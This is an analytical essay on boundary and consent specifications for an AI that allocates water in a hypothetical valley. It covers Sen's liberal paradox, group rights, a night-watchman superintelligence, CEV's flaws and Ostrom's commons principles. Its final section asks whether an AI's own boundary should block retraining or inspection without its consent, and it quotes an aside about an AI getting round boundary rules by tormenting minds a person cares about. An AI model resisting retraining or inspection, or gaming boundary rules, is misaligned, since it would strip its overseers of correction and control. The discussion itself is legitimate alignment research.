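Counting the 1 at all raises a more basic problem. The AI didn't lock the door, and Dalrymple doesn't count an omission as an impact. On his reading, inaction scores zero and entry scores something worse, so the AI never enters, however small w is. The weighted total does count the 1, which changes the rule from "do not violate boundaries" to "minimise violations by anyone". The philosopher Robert Nozick called the second rule a utilitarianism of rights, and objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that it permits violating one innocent person's rights to prevent more violations elsewhere. An AI that follows it could lock up one resident to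 stop two others from being locked up. It seems safer to use the total only for choosing among actions the AI already has authority to take.

### Sen's theorem

Giving persons priority can cause trouble even when nobody is harming anyone. The economist Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no rule for ranking social outcomes can always meet three conditions and still leave a best option:

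- The rule works for any preferences that people might have.
- If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the rule ranks it higher. Economists call this the weak Pareto principle.
- At least two people each have a small personal sphere, meaning at least one pair of outcomes that the rule ranks however that person does.

Sen's example of a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* can easily be set in Mara's house. Mara would like to read the book, but she would rather her disapproving brother had to read it. He would prefer that nobody read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Mara enjoy it.

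| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | Brother reads | Mara reads | Nobody reads |
| Brother | Nobody reads | Brother reads | Mara reads |

Mara and her brother each decide whether to read the book. Within Mara's sphere, "Mara reads" therefore ranks above "nobody reads", and within her brother's, "nobody reads" ranks above "brother reads". But both prefer "brother reads" to "Mara reads". The ranking is circular, so every option has another above it.

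*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Geist 2009), a lecture on Sen's paper, sets out the general proof for two people, which has only three cases. Each person decides between a pair of outcomes, and the two pairs may share one outcome, as with the book. If the pairs are the same, the two people can disagree about which outcome is better. If the pairs don't overlap, call the outcomes w, x, y and z. One person decides between x and y and ranks the four w, x, y, z. The other decides between z and w and ranks them y, z, w, x. The first person's sphere puts x above y, and the second's puts z above w. Since both prefer y to z and w to x, the rankings again form a circle: x above y, y above z, z above w and w above x.

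For the valley, this means a specification can't both guarantee personal spheres and forbid every plan that all the residents like less than another available plan. Under some combinations of the residents' preferences, the verifier would have to reject every plan, including doing nothing.

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Sen's theorem to chatbots that learn from human ratings, and concludes that any such system will be misaligned with every user in some respect. This doesn't follow, because Sen showed only that each rule fails for some possible set of preferences, not that it fails for everybody's actual ones. Mishra's illustration, with two raters and three statements about a political party, also doesn't produce a circular ranking. Under the spheres he describes, the second statement ranks highest, followed by the third and then the first, which agrees with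 the raters' only unanimous preference.

### Ways around the theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people may waive their rights. If both siblings insist on their rights, Mara reads the book, which is her brother's worst outcome. If he waives his right to leave it unread, he reads it and both are better off. If he agrees freely, this violates nobody's boundaries, but an AI that watched him to make sure he finished the book would intrude on him much more than the book does.

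Saari and Petron (2019), in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, would limit each person's sphere to choices that don't impose a "strong negative externality" on anyone else. An externality is strong if I choose X over Y and you prefer Y to X with at least one other option in between. They prove that this restriction prevents circles, and that in every one of Sen's circles each person suffers at least one strong externality. They compare the restriction to noise laws, which the authorities enforce only when somebody minds enough to complain.

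As a rule for an AI, this gives far too much power to busybodies. Mara prefers "brother reads" to "nobody reads" with one option in between, so he can't decide to leave the book alone. He prefers "nobody reads" to "Mara reads" with one option in between, so she can't decide to read it. Each loses control over their own reading because the other has a preference about it. If "brother reads" were impossible, no option would fall between the other two, and Mara could decide again. Her right to read therefore depends on whether the AI lists "brother reads", an option her brother would never choose.

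A more promising reply holds that Sen described rights wrongly. Geist reports an example from a 1992 paper by the economist Wulf Gaertner and colleagues, adapted here to the siblings. Each picks a white or a blue shirt without knowing the other's choice. Mara wants to match, and her brother wants to differ. Listing her own shirt first, Mara ranks the outcomes from best to worst as white–white, blue–blue, blue–white and white–blue. She is cautious, so she picks blue, which at worst gives her third choice, while white could give her last. Her brother picks white for similar reasons, so the outcome is blue–white. Mara would have preferred white–white, which differs only in her own shirt. Sen's condition therefore counts this as a failure to respect her sphere, although nobody stopped her from wearing white.

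On this view, a right protects the act of choosing but doesn't guarantee the result the person wanted. This fits the definition of a boundary violation well, but it doesn't remove the inefficiency. The siblings, choosing freely, still end up with an outcome that both like less than another, much as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Saari and Petron note that tit-for-tat, in which each cooperates if the other did last time, can sustain the better outcome if the situation keeps recurring and both care enough about the future.

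Redefining freedom doesn't solve the problem either. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* (List, 2004) shows that a version of it affects republican freedom, which roughly means not being subject to another's arbitrary power. Mapping Ignorance describes a later result by the philosopher Hun Chung that extends the theorem to people who conceptualise the same events differently. The AI should probably protect the spheres and let people trade to reach outcomes they prefer, even if a few plans that everyone dislikes go ahead. Sen thought that liberty might depend less on rules of social choice than on people learning to respect one another's personal choices.

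### Minorities within minorities

In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the political philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguishes two things a minority group may ask for. External protections shield the group from decisions by the larger society, such as a law against outsiders buying up an indigenous people's land. Internal restrictions limit what the group's members may do, for the sake of tradition or solidarity. Kymlicka supports external protections that make groups more equal and generally opposes internal restrictions on basic liberties. In the valley, the AI could stop the town from draining the cooperative's spring but refuse to help the cooperative punish a farmer who talks to a newspaper.

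Protecting a group from outsiders can be hard to separate from restricting its members. Kymlicka points out that people who can't sell their land to outsiders also can't use it as security for a loan, so the rule that protects their land also limits their ability to borrow. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), Julia Martinez challenged her tribe's rule that children of men who married outsiders could be members but children of women who did so could not. The US Supreme Court held that the federal law she relied on didn't allow her suit against the tribe. The decision protected the tribe from outside control but left Martinez without a remedy in federal court.

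Kymlicka distinguishes between judging that a group treats its members unjustly and having the authority to force it to stop. He reserves coercion for gross and systematic violations such as slavery. In less extreme cases, he considers how far the members agree with the practice and whether dissenters can leave.

Chandran Kukathas gives leaving a much larger role. In *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), he bases a group's authority on freedom of association. A group may run itself by illiberal rules, but nobody may stop a member from leaving, and a wider society must be willing to take that person in. Under this approach, outsiders don't have to judge every custom, and Mara would be free of her brother.

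The political theorist Susan Moller Okin replied in *"Mistresses of Their Own Destiny"* (2002) that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. A girl with little schooling who marries young may have no income outside the group and may never have learned to think of leaving as possible. Okin also thought it unfair to make women choose between accepting their subordination and losing their family and culture. Kukathas maintains that a person who would lose a great deal by leaving is still free to leave, and he worries more about a state with enough power to reform every group within its borders.

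The Canadian case *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970) is a good test of his position. A Hutterite colony, which held all property in common, expelled members who had joined another church. They asked for a share of the colony's assets, and the Supreme Court of Canada refused. They could leave, but they received nothing for their years of work. If the valley's cooperative keeps the water rights of anyone who resigns, its farmers face much the same situation.

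Okin's argument seems stronger for the AI's purposes, because a bare right to leave is too easy to satisfy. The specification could ask whether a member can physically go, take a share of the assets, contact outsiders beforehand and find somewhere to live. If not, the AI shouldn't assume the member agreed to the group's internal decisions, but it still wouldn't have permission to intervene. The test also doesn't work for young children, who can't leave even the best families.

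### A night watchman for states

Leaving is even harder when the collective is a state, because another state has to let you in. Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) proposes a superintelligent AI (ASI) that would keep the peace between states and leave most other matters to them. It would prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and genocide, and stop anyone from building a rival superintelligence that it couldn't trust. It would also guard against permanent AI-enforced authoritarianism. National police would still handle ordinary murders. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the AI would warn Russia that the attack would fail. If Russia went ahead anyway, the AI would destroy its weapons without injuring people. Neyman learned after writing the proposal that Dalrymple and Eric Drexler had considered something very similar in 2022.

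So the proposal is mostly non-interference inside a state, with exceptions for catastrophes. One commenter asks what the AI would do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. This would be domestic law enforcement if Taiwan is inside China's boundary and an invasion if Taiwan has its own, and the rule against invasion doesn't determine which is the case. Neyman acknowledges the problem and says an explicit exception for Taiwan might, regrettably, be necessary to get China's agreement. That would leave about 23 million people without the protection the AI is meant to provide.

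The same commenter asks about a state that brutally oppresses its citizens, or that begins a genocide against a regional minority which then tries to secede. Neyman partly answers this by listing genocide among the things the AI should prevent, but doesn't say how severe oppression must be before the AI intervenes, or whether the AI should protect the new border once the killing stops. If the AI protects the border, any region might hope to gain independence by provoking its government, but if it doesn't, the survivors will again be ruled by the government that tried to kill them.

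For ambiguous cases, Neyman suggests deferring to a panel of people, a simulation of such a panel, or whatever the world powers would agree to in a fair bargain weighted by their power. The bargain seems like a bad way to handle secession, since a persecuted minority has almost no power and its government has an army.

Another commenter notes that war is today's last resort when negotiations fail, so banning it changes everybody's fallback. On Earth, the new fallback might be present property rights without war, but unclaimed resources in space have no equivalent. Several others object to the concentration of force itself. One of them would prefer separate watchmen with separate territories and free movement between them, which is close to Kukathas's right to leave.

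### The responsibility to protect

Governments have tried to write an exception to non-interference. In 2001 an international commission set up by Canada proposed that sovereignty includes a responsibility to protect one's population, and that other states may step in when a government fails to do so. A United Nations summit endorsed a narrower version in 2005, limited to genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. States declared themselves ready to act through the Security Council, case by case, if another state is manifestly failing to protect its people from these crimes and peaceful means are inadequate.

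Its supporters often cite Kenya as a success. Violence after the disputed election of December 2007 killed more than 1,000 people, and mediation led by Kofi Annan produced a power-sharing agreement within about two months, without an invasion.

The record of military action is much worse. In March 2011 the Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians in Libya, and NATO's air campaign continued until rebels had overthrown and killed Muammar Gaddafi. Britain's House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee concluded in 2016 that the government had failed to verify the threat to civilians, and that a limited intervention had drifted into a policy of regime change. The political scientist Alan Kuperman estimated in 2013 that the intervention made the war about six times as long and increased the death toll at least sevenfold. He assumed that Gaddafi would otherwise have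 won quickly without a massacre, which others dispute.

Russia vetoed more than a dozen draft resolutions on Syria, often together with China. When more than 700,000 Rohingya fled from Myanmar to Bangladesh after August 2017, the Council authorised no coercive action. The principle has therefore failed both to trigger intervention and to stop one from expanding. A specification with a similar exception needs conditions for starting and stopping intervention, and a judge who isn't a party to the conflict.

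An AI that could disarm an army without hurting anyone would considerably reduce the losses from entry, as if the 4 in Mara's case had fallen to 0.5. This is part of the appeal of Neyman's proposal. But the prospect of heavy losses is also one of the few things that stop powerful states from intervening whenever they disapprove of a neighbour.

### Serving what a group wants

Thomas Cederborg (2025) argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that any powerful AI built to do what a group as a whole wants is dangerous for individuals, whichever procedure defines the group's will. If he is right, building such an AI is not a safe way to avoid ranking the group's boundaries against those of its members.

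Suppose the AI's procedure always chooses an option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote. If 51 per cent agree on everything and would mildly enjoy seeing the other 49 per cent suffer, the AI hurts the 49 per cent as much as it can. A majority with an all-powerful AI doesn't have to consider the risk of revolt or civil war, as majorities do now.

Adding up everyone's preferences, after rescaling them so that each person's have the same variance, can let one person dictate the outcome in a different way. Suppose Bob will accept exactly one of ten million possible plans and finds the rest equally worthless. After rescaling, he prefers that plan to any other by about √10,000,000, or 3,162, points. If his 499 neighbours each have preferences spread evenly from worst to best, each neighbour's rescaled preferences span about 3.5 points, or roughly 1,730 in total. Bob's plan therefore wins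 even if it is the worst possible one for all of them.

Cederborg mainly criticises a version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. In this version, delegates for each person bargain, and if they fail to agree, a lottery picks one delegate's favourite outcome. A reader of *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* suggests that the flaw would appear with just five people, one of them a sadist. An example with invented numbers supports this. Four residents each get 10 from any plan that one of the four would choose. If the fifth, Bill, only wants all the water, his plan gives the others 0, and each can expect (4 × 10 + 0)/5 = 8 from the lottery. If Bill wants to hurt them and his plan gives each of them −100, each can expect (40 − 100)/5 = −12, so they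 will accept almost anything he asks for. Bill doesn't need to threaten anyone, because his sincere wish to harm them already lowers what they can expect if bargaining fails.

Yudkowsky has since added a note acknowledging this feature, and writes that trying CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans". Cederborg argues that restricting the delegates to plans that make nobody worse off doesn't fix the proposal, because among billions of people every plan makes somebody worse off, including doing nothing.

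His general argument uses Dave, who likes to crack his knuckles. Everyone else would like the AI to change Dave so that he no longer wants to, and nobody has any view about autonomy. No AI can both do what the group wants, which requires changing Dave, and give each person meaningful influence over which preferences about that person it adopts, which requires leaving him alone. A whole and its parts can want or need quite different things. Cederborg compares the conflict to a man who wants to upload his mind to a computer and discard his body, which would kill every one of his cells.

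Dave's case harms one person, but a similar case can harm all 500 residents of the valley. Suppose each resident has one private habit, values keeping it at 1,000, and values ending any other resident's habit at 1. If the valley votes on the habits one at a time, every habit loses by 499 to 1. Each resident gains 499 from the end of the others' habits and loses 1,000 from the end of their own. An AI that carried out these votes would leave every resident worse off.

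A better procedure would avoid this last result. All 500 prefer keeping every habit to banning every habit, so a vote between those two packages would keep them all. That vote wouldn't protect Dave if his habit were the only one in question. Real people also care about autonomy, which Cederborg excludes by assumption, and they can write protections for individuals into a group's procedures, as constitutions do. Cederborg would presumably answer that nothing guarantees they will. Charbel-Raphaël, another reader, objects that nobody should build an AI with that much independent power. Cederborg replies that the analysis is still useful if somebody might eventually build one.

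The most convincing reply comes from his own first example, which shows that majority rule is tolerable when the majority's power has limits. An AI that carries out the cooperative's votes on canal water, and can't do anything else to the farmers, is much less dangerous than one that carries out humanity's will with no constraints. This also means that a boundary rule has to be part of the AI's aims, not a constraint on an AI with other aims. In a comment under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, Cederborg observes that a clever AI that wanted to hurt someone could leave that person's membrane intact and instead create and torment minds that the person would care about.

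His own remedy is to give people influence over the preferences that refer to them. This resembles persons-first and has the same problem in the typhoid case, because Mara would veto any preference that she stay away from the well. Her brother's wish that she come home for dinner also refers to both of them, so it isn't clear whose influence should count.

### A rule for the valley

The specification writers could combine parts of these rules, in order:

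1. The AI never helps anyone to cut off a person's drinking water, prevent a call for help or keep an adult from leaving, except under the next clause.
2. It may help to enforce a restriction that protects other people if the law authorises it, the evidence shows a serious risk, no milder measure would work and the order has an end date.
3. Otherwise it leaves a collective's internal decisions alone and passes requests for help to whoever has authority to act.
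4. When it compares the actions still open to it, it charges each intrusion once, to the innermost collective, unless an outer one suffers separate damage.

Under the first clause, the AI doesn't help Mara's brother with the lock. Under the third, it sends her message to the police rather than opening the door itself, so help will sometimes arrive too late. The writers could authorise it to unlock doors in an emergency, but this would lead to some wrongful entries.

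Under this rule, the vote on the orchards is easier to resolve. If half a unit covers the household's drinking, cooking and washing for the season, the AI keeps that half unit flowing to the household and sends the other one and a half units to the orchards, as the members decided. Mara has no claim under the rule to water for the roses.

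## Deciding who may open a collective's boundary

Under the valley's priority rule, the AI must leave the cooperative's internal decisions alone, so it must be able to tell when the cooperative has made one. Suppose the cooperative owns a small dam, and the town asks the cooperative to open the gate because the taps are running low. The chair says yes on the phone. Opening the gate is a favour to the town if the chair's yes counts as the cooperative's agreement, but otherwise the AI would be taking the farmers' water.

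### Boundaries that open from the inside

A specification that protects boundaries also needs consent procedures, so that Dalrymple's surgeon can operate on a willing patient. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* Dalrymple credits Critch with a broader idea called "boundary protocols", the procedures by which one system opens its boundary to another. In February 2024, Dalrymple thought such protocols would be strictly better than his own version of boundaries if they worked, but he couldn't see how to work out the mathematics.

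Under a protocol, each side's decision rule has to keep operating, as it does when Critch's two paramecia exchange DNA. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he explicitly speculates that standard protocols of this kind tend to emerge wherever living systems form colonies, and that there is a theorem to prove about this.

A comment under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* points out that many viruses enter a cell without tearing a hole in it, because the cell takes them in. The cell's decision rule runs just as it does when the cell takes in nutrients, so the paramecium test seems to count the infection as consent. The test could exclude anything that destroys the decision rule, which the virus does and nutrients don't, but then a patient could never consent to euthanasia, and the cooperative could never vote to dissolve itself.

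The Belmont Report, the 1979 American statement of principles for experiments on people, offers a better answer from research ethics. Critch admires it as a guide to how a powerful non-human institution (science) should treat human beings. It requires that the person had the relevant information, understood it and agreed voluntarily. A dying patient or a dissolving cooperative can meet these conditions, but an infected cell doesn't meet the first. Unfortunately, measuring infiltration doesn't show whether the conditions are met.

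### What later work has added

Nobody seems to have written down the mathematics that Dalrymple wanted. As of August 2026, *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, a LessWrong tag page that the user Chipmonk created in 2023, listed one post from 2025, Zarncke's on finding agents, and none from 2026. The tag page is weak evidence, since people forget to tag things. Most of the new work on consent comes from researchers who study software agents and robots, and it covers parts of the problem.

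Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, considers what happens when a person gives permission to one robot, which passes the job to a second, which passes it to a third. Each robot may interpret the permission reasonably and the last one may still do something the person never agreed to. Haklidir proposes that every consent carry a record of six things:

- who consented
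- which actions they allowed
- where
- during what period
- what they ruled out
- whether the robot may pass the permission on (by default, it may not)

A risk score then determines when to ask again. In Haklidir's hospital example, a patient agrees to "daily care", and three hours later the third robot in a chain is about to give a pill. With each factor scaled from 0 to 1, the score is

$$0.4 \times \underbrace{0.6}_{\text{irreversibility}} + 0.2 \times \underbrace{0.375}_{\text{delay}} + 0.2 \times \underbrace{0.6}_{\text{length of chain}} + 0.2 \times \underbrace{0.3}_{\text{vagueness}} = 0.495.$$

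This score exceeds the threshold of 0.45, so the robot asks the patient. Moving a pillow scores 0.215, so the robot does it without asking. The weights and threshold are illustrative, and Haklidir says setting them properly needs experiments. The robot must ask a human before any fully irreversible action, whatever the score.

At the dam, that last rule would be a nuisance because the board would have to approve every release, since released water can't be put back. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that asking for explicit consent to every decision is likely to fail, as it did with cookie banners, which people learned to click away. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) suggests approving rules instead of individual actions. The AI acts freely within the range the rules allow, asks at the edge of that range, and outside it either refers the decision upward or does nothing.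 The board could, for example, approve all releases of up to half a unit a day through August.

*Anumati* (2026) presents a formal model of consent for software agents that accept the terms of the services they use. It notes that under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law most US states have adopted, an electronic agent's contract binds the person it acts for, even if that person doesn't know about the contract. The cooperative's bargaining AI could therefore commit the farmers to a release that none of them has heard of. A court might enforce the contract even though it would fail the Belmont Report's first test.

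All of this assumes that a person or organisation has already consented. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) describes itself as the start of the formal study of how a group consents. In its model, a group only removes the options it finds indefensible, rather than picking a winner as in an election, and something else chooses among the rest. This suits the valley, because the farmers could rule out some release plans and leave the AI to pick from the others. The model still leaves open how to combine the farmers' separate views.

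### A board that says yes and no

The cooperative's rules require its board to open the gate if the drought is severe and the dam is safe, and to keep it shut otherwise. The three board members vote.

| | The drought is severe | The dam is safe | Open the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Treasurer | Yes | No | No |
| Secretary | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

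The committee voting on the orchards' water faced the same problem, which philosophers call the discursive dilemma. It is worse here because the town is waiting for an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces the modern discussion to legal scholars who noticed the problem in courts with several judges. A court can vote on the premises and deduce the verdict, or vote directly on the verdict. With the votes above, the first procedure opens the gate and the second keeps it shut.

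The board could also take the questions in a fixed order and let earlier answers constrain later ones. If it votes on the drought and then the dam, the gate opens. If it votes on the drought and then the gate, the gate stays shut, and the board is committed to the view that the dam is unsafe, which two of its three members reject. If it votes on the dam and then the gate, the gate also stays shut, but the board is committed to denying that there is a severe drought. Whoever sets the order can therefore decide whether the gate opens and, if it stays shut, what the official reason is.

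Computer scientists can merge databases that contradict each other by picking the consistent position closest to all of them. That method doesn't help here because three positions tie. "Severe, safe, open", "severe, unsafe, shut" and "not severe, safe, shut" each disagree with four of the nine individual votes.

No cleverer procedure avoids the difficulty entirely. Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved in 2007 that, for sets of questions linked like these, only a dictatorship meets four conditions:

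- The procedure works whatever consistent views the members hold.
- The group answers every question, and its answers are consistent.
- Its answer to each question depends only on the members' votes on that question.
- If the members all agree on an answer, so does the group.

In a dictatorship in this sense, one fixed member's answers always become the group's. A group can avoid this only by giving up one of the conditions, and voting on the premises gives up the third.

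For consent, it seems best to weaken the second and allow the group to reach no answer. A boundary can stay closed until its owner agrees to open it, whereas a court must reach a verdict. The specification could require a majority for each premise and another for opening the gate. The board above would then have failed to consent, without having declared the dam unsafe. This rule favours the status quo, so the town's water supply would stay low while the board debates.

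The writers have to fix the procedure before anyone makes a request. If the AI chooses the procedure afterwards, the AI decides whether the cooperative has agreed.

### Leaders who agree for other people

In December 1835 a small group of Cherokee leaders signed the Treaty of New Echota, which gave up the nation's land east of the Mississippi. The elected principal chief, John Ross, and the national council had not authorised them, and thousands of Cherokees signed petitions against the treaty. The US Senate ratified it anyway, treating the signatures of a few leaders as the consent of the whole nation. The army began to force the Cherokees out in 1838, and thousands died.

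An AI could make the same mistake with much less malice, because its instructions usually come from whoever can log in. *The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, 2026) separates who controls a decision from who authorised it. Permissions, vetoes and control of the agenda are evidence only of who controls it. Low resistance doesn't prove consent either, since people may keep quiet because they have nowhere else to go or because objecting would do them too much harm.

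Farzulla's strict principle is that a decision binds nobody who didn't authorise it. A looser version weights people by their stake in the outcome. If person i has stake s_i, a decision has authorisation when

$$\sum_{i \text{ consents}} s_i \;\ge\; \theta \sum_{i} s_i,$$

where θ is a threshold between 0 and 1. At θ = 1, everyone with a stake has a veto.

Suppose the cooperative would lose ten units from the release. Five farms at the far end of the canal would lose eight of them and vote against it, while the other 35 farms would lose two between them and vote for it. Consent is 87.5 per cent by headcount but only 20 per cent if each vote is weighted by the farm's share of the loss, so under weighted voting the release fails at any threshold above 20 per cent. Weighting votes this way seems a real improvement on a show of hands.

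But the townspeople also have a stake, because they would gain the ten units. If they count, the total stake is 20. The town's 10 and the 35 farms' 2 make 12, or 60 per cent, so a simple majority now authorises releasing water from somebody else's dam. Counting stakes this way gives anyone who badly wants what is inside a boundary a vote on opening it. Farzulla says that whoever uses the rule must defend their choice of who counts as affected. For the dam, the specification should first settle whose boundary it is, and use stakes only to weight the members' votes.

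Farzulla notes that a simple record of consent doesn't show whether someone agreed enthusiastically, reluctantly, or because their other options were unacceptable. A farmer may vote with the chair only because they can't afford to leave the cooperative.

### Deciding for those who can't

Some systems with standing can't consent, so someone else has to decide for them. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that an adult can decide, and it requires a separate test for each decision. Someone who can't manage a loan may still be able to refuse a visitor. If a person can't make a decision, whoever makes it for them must act in that person's best interests, consider their wishes and look for a less restrictive option. Many American states put more weight on what the patient would have chosen.

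Children gradually acquire the ability to decide for themselves. In the *Gillick* case (1985), Britain's House of Lords held that a child under 16 can consent to medical treatment if the child understands enough about it. The date of birth that an AI gets from a population register is a poor guide to what a fifteen-year-old understands.

A river has no past wishes to consult. New Zealand's law on the Whanganui created an office of two people to speak for the river, one nominated by the Crown and the other by the iwi. This at least prevents the government from consenting to its own projects on the river's behalf. The valley's wetland needs a similar arrangement, because a guardian chosen by the town alone would probably think mostly about wells. The writers could also limit what a guardian may agree to. Mara can let her own garden die, but the wetland's guardian shouldn't be able to give up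 the minimum summer flow.

*The Roboagents Are Coming!*, an essay in the *Hastings Center Report*, considers patients who appoint a chatbot to make medical decisions if they lose capacity. The chatbot might be a personal companion that has known the patient for years, or a system with no training on the patient's values. The second system's decisions are hard to distinguish from a stranger's guesses. In the valley, the AI that allocates water shouldn't be anyone's guardian, because it would be deciding on its own requests for water.

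### Rules that last

We have decent evidence on how groups manage shared water, much of it from irrigation. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom examined communities that had long shared resources, and proposed eight design principles common to the successful ones. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) checked these principles against 91 later studies, rating each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73. The nine purely theoretical papers averaged 2.33, so much of the criticism came from papers without new data.

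They also coded 77 cases for whether each principle was present and whether the community managed its resource successfully over the long term. Many cases lacked information on some principles, so the number of cases differs by principle.

| Principle | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules on who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Most people affected by the rules can help change them | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
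| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Outside authorities don't challenge users' right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Organisation in nested layers | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Clear membership and accountable monitors have strong support. Nesting, which matters most for a specification with many levels, has the weakest support of all the principles and is the only one that is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level (p = 0.065).

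These are correlations, and a community that gets along well may find it easier to keep a membership list. The causation can also run in reverse. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 community forests in India that found forests with hired guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hire guards when a forest is already degraded.

People can also have a formal say in the rules without any real influence over them. In the Tanzanian village of Endabeg, residents belonged to the assembly that was supposed to manage the grazing land, but the assembly didn't work and the management failed. Some critics worry that powerful locals or officials take over such bodies while keeping the appearance of participation. An AI that checks only whether the cooperative held a vote would miss such problems.

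The valley's AI is a monitor as well as an allocator, and evidence from two forests in Nepal suggests that the farmers should be able to inspect its records and have the AI corrected. In one forest, the users hired two guards, paid them and supervised their work. In the other, local authorities paid the guards and the users had no such role, and people were beginning to take too much timber.

The review also gives some support for reserving half a unit for Mara's household, as the priority rule does. The *acequias*, communal irrigation systems in Taos Valley, New Mexico, divide water by landholding in good years, but in dry years they make sure each member has enough to survive. Irrigators in Peru have a similar custom.

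Jacopo Baggio and colleagues (2016) later compared 69 cases and found that which principles matter depends on the resource. Clear membership mattered more for mobile resources such as fish, and monitoring mattered more for static ones such as forests or the water in an irrigation system. Rules that fit local conditions, and benefits in proportion to what people put in, mattered for every type of resource. None of this research tested whether the principles hold when an AI manages the resource. Cox and colleagues were also unsure whether the principles apply to systems much larger than a community.

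### An entry for the dam

The writers need to record who can consent to opening each boundary, what procedure they must follow, how the group can withdraw consent, and what the AI does when representatives disagree. The entry for the dam might look like this.

| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Whose consent | The forty farms, through their elected board |
| Procedure | A board majority that the drought is severe, another that the dam is safe, and a third for the release; then a vote of the farms, weighted by expected losses |
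| What it covers | Up to ten units for the town's taps, until 31 August, at no more than half a unit a day |
| Passing it on | The bargaining AI may arrange times but not amounts |
| Withdrawal | Any board member can pause the release; the board must then meet within two days |
| Disagreement | The gate stays shut, except when the dam's engineer orders a release to save the dam |

The entry should state the purpose because AI systems rarely do only one job. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective control requires separate authorisation for each use. If the town wants to sell the water to a bottling plant, it has to ask for authorisation again.

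*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, distinguishes actions that every relevant party must authorize from actions that any one party can authorize. It warns that a system that silently assumes one party is enough will act without proper authority. The dam's entry uses both rules. Opening the gate requires approval from the board and the farms, while a single board member can pause the release. One stubborn member could therefore delay the town's water for two days, which seems tolerable if the town has storage. The engineer has an exception because keeping the gate shut during a flood may be more dangerous than opening it.

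Withdrawal can be hard to enforce. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* points out that when someone revokes consent partway through a job, other AI agents may carry on as if it still held. If the treasurer pauses the release, the bargaining AI may get the message within a second while the gate controller is still following Thursday's schedule. The controller should therefore check that the permission is still valid each time before it opens the gate, and keep the gate shut if it gets no answer. The daily limit also matters, because the board can't recall water that has already reached the town. With the limit, the most the board can lose before the next check is half a unit.

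## Deciding whether to protect the AI system's own boundary

The bargaining AI that represents the forty farms doesn't have an entry in the valley's specification yet. It has an inside and an outside in Critch's sense, because messages come in, offers go out, and internal processing connects the two. If the specification protected this boundary as it protects Mara's, engineers couldn't retrain the AI without its agreement, or read its internal states, since that would count as exfiltration. The writers need to know what they would be protecting before they decide whether an AI should have such protection.

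### Five candidates for one AI

Suppose the cooperative rents the AI from a software company. Training produced a large file of numbers, called the weights, which determines how the AI responds. On market days the company runs forty copies at once, called instances, one for each farm. Each instance has its own conversation, but all forty share a name and manner, called a persona, and exchange notes to work as a team. The company owns the computers and can switch to a different model overnight.

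| What the boundary encloses | One farm's conversation ends | The company retrains the model | The company deletes every copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Nothing is lost | The old system ends | The system ends |
| One instance | That instance ends | A conversation still running on the old weights continues | Every instance ends |
| The persona | It continues | It continues if its character survives | It ends, unless another model can take it on |
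| The team | It continues with 39 members | It continues with changed members | It ends, unless another model takes over |
| The company | It continues | This is ordinary business | It loses an asset |

Mara has one body, one train of thought and one character, which stay together, so nobody has to ask which of them her boundary encloses. For an AI, copying separates them. Suppose the writers gave each instance a weight of 0.1, the same as a household. The valley's 500 residents have a weight of 1 each, so the AI would outweigh all of them combined once the company ran 5,001 copies. The writers could prevent this by giving the whole deployment one fixed weight, but they would then no longer be protecting individual instances.

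Engineers can also average the weights of two related models to make one working model, and it's hard to say whether this ends two systems or continues both. Editing a single model causes problems more often. If the boundary were drawn around the weights, correcting any fault would violate it, while a boundary around the persona would allow almost any change that preserved the AI's character.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) runs into the same difficulty in counting digital individuals. Tying each individual to a piece of hardware doesn't help much, because one machine can run several models. One alternative is to count computation, but a specification based on that measure would give a wasteful program more protection than an efficient one that does the same job.

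### Research on AI identity

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask which of these candidates, if any, could be a mind. Hardware is a poor candidate because one conversation can move from a server in New York to one in Texas, and a single chip can serve many conversations at once. The model in general is also a poor candidate because it behaves so differently across contexts that no coherent set of desires fits it. Beckmann and Butlin favour the model as it runs in one conversation, along with two views that define the individual partly by its persona.

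The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that the lasting conversation partner is an illusion, because only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model stores intermediate results for every word fragment it reads, and later steps draw on them. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the prediction at the 101st fragment uses 64,000 links to these earlier results, each carrying 128 numbers. Birch could answer that a computer can rebuild all of these results from the transcript and the weights.

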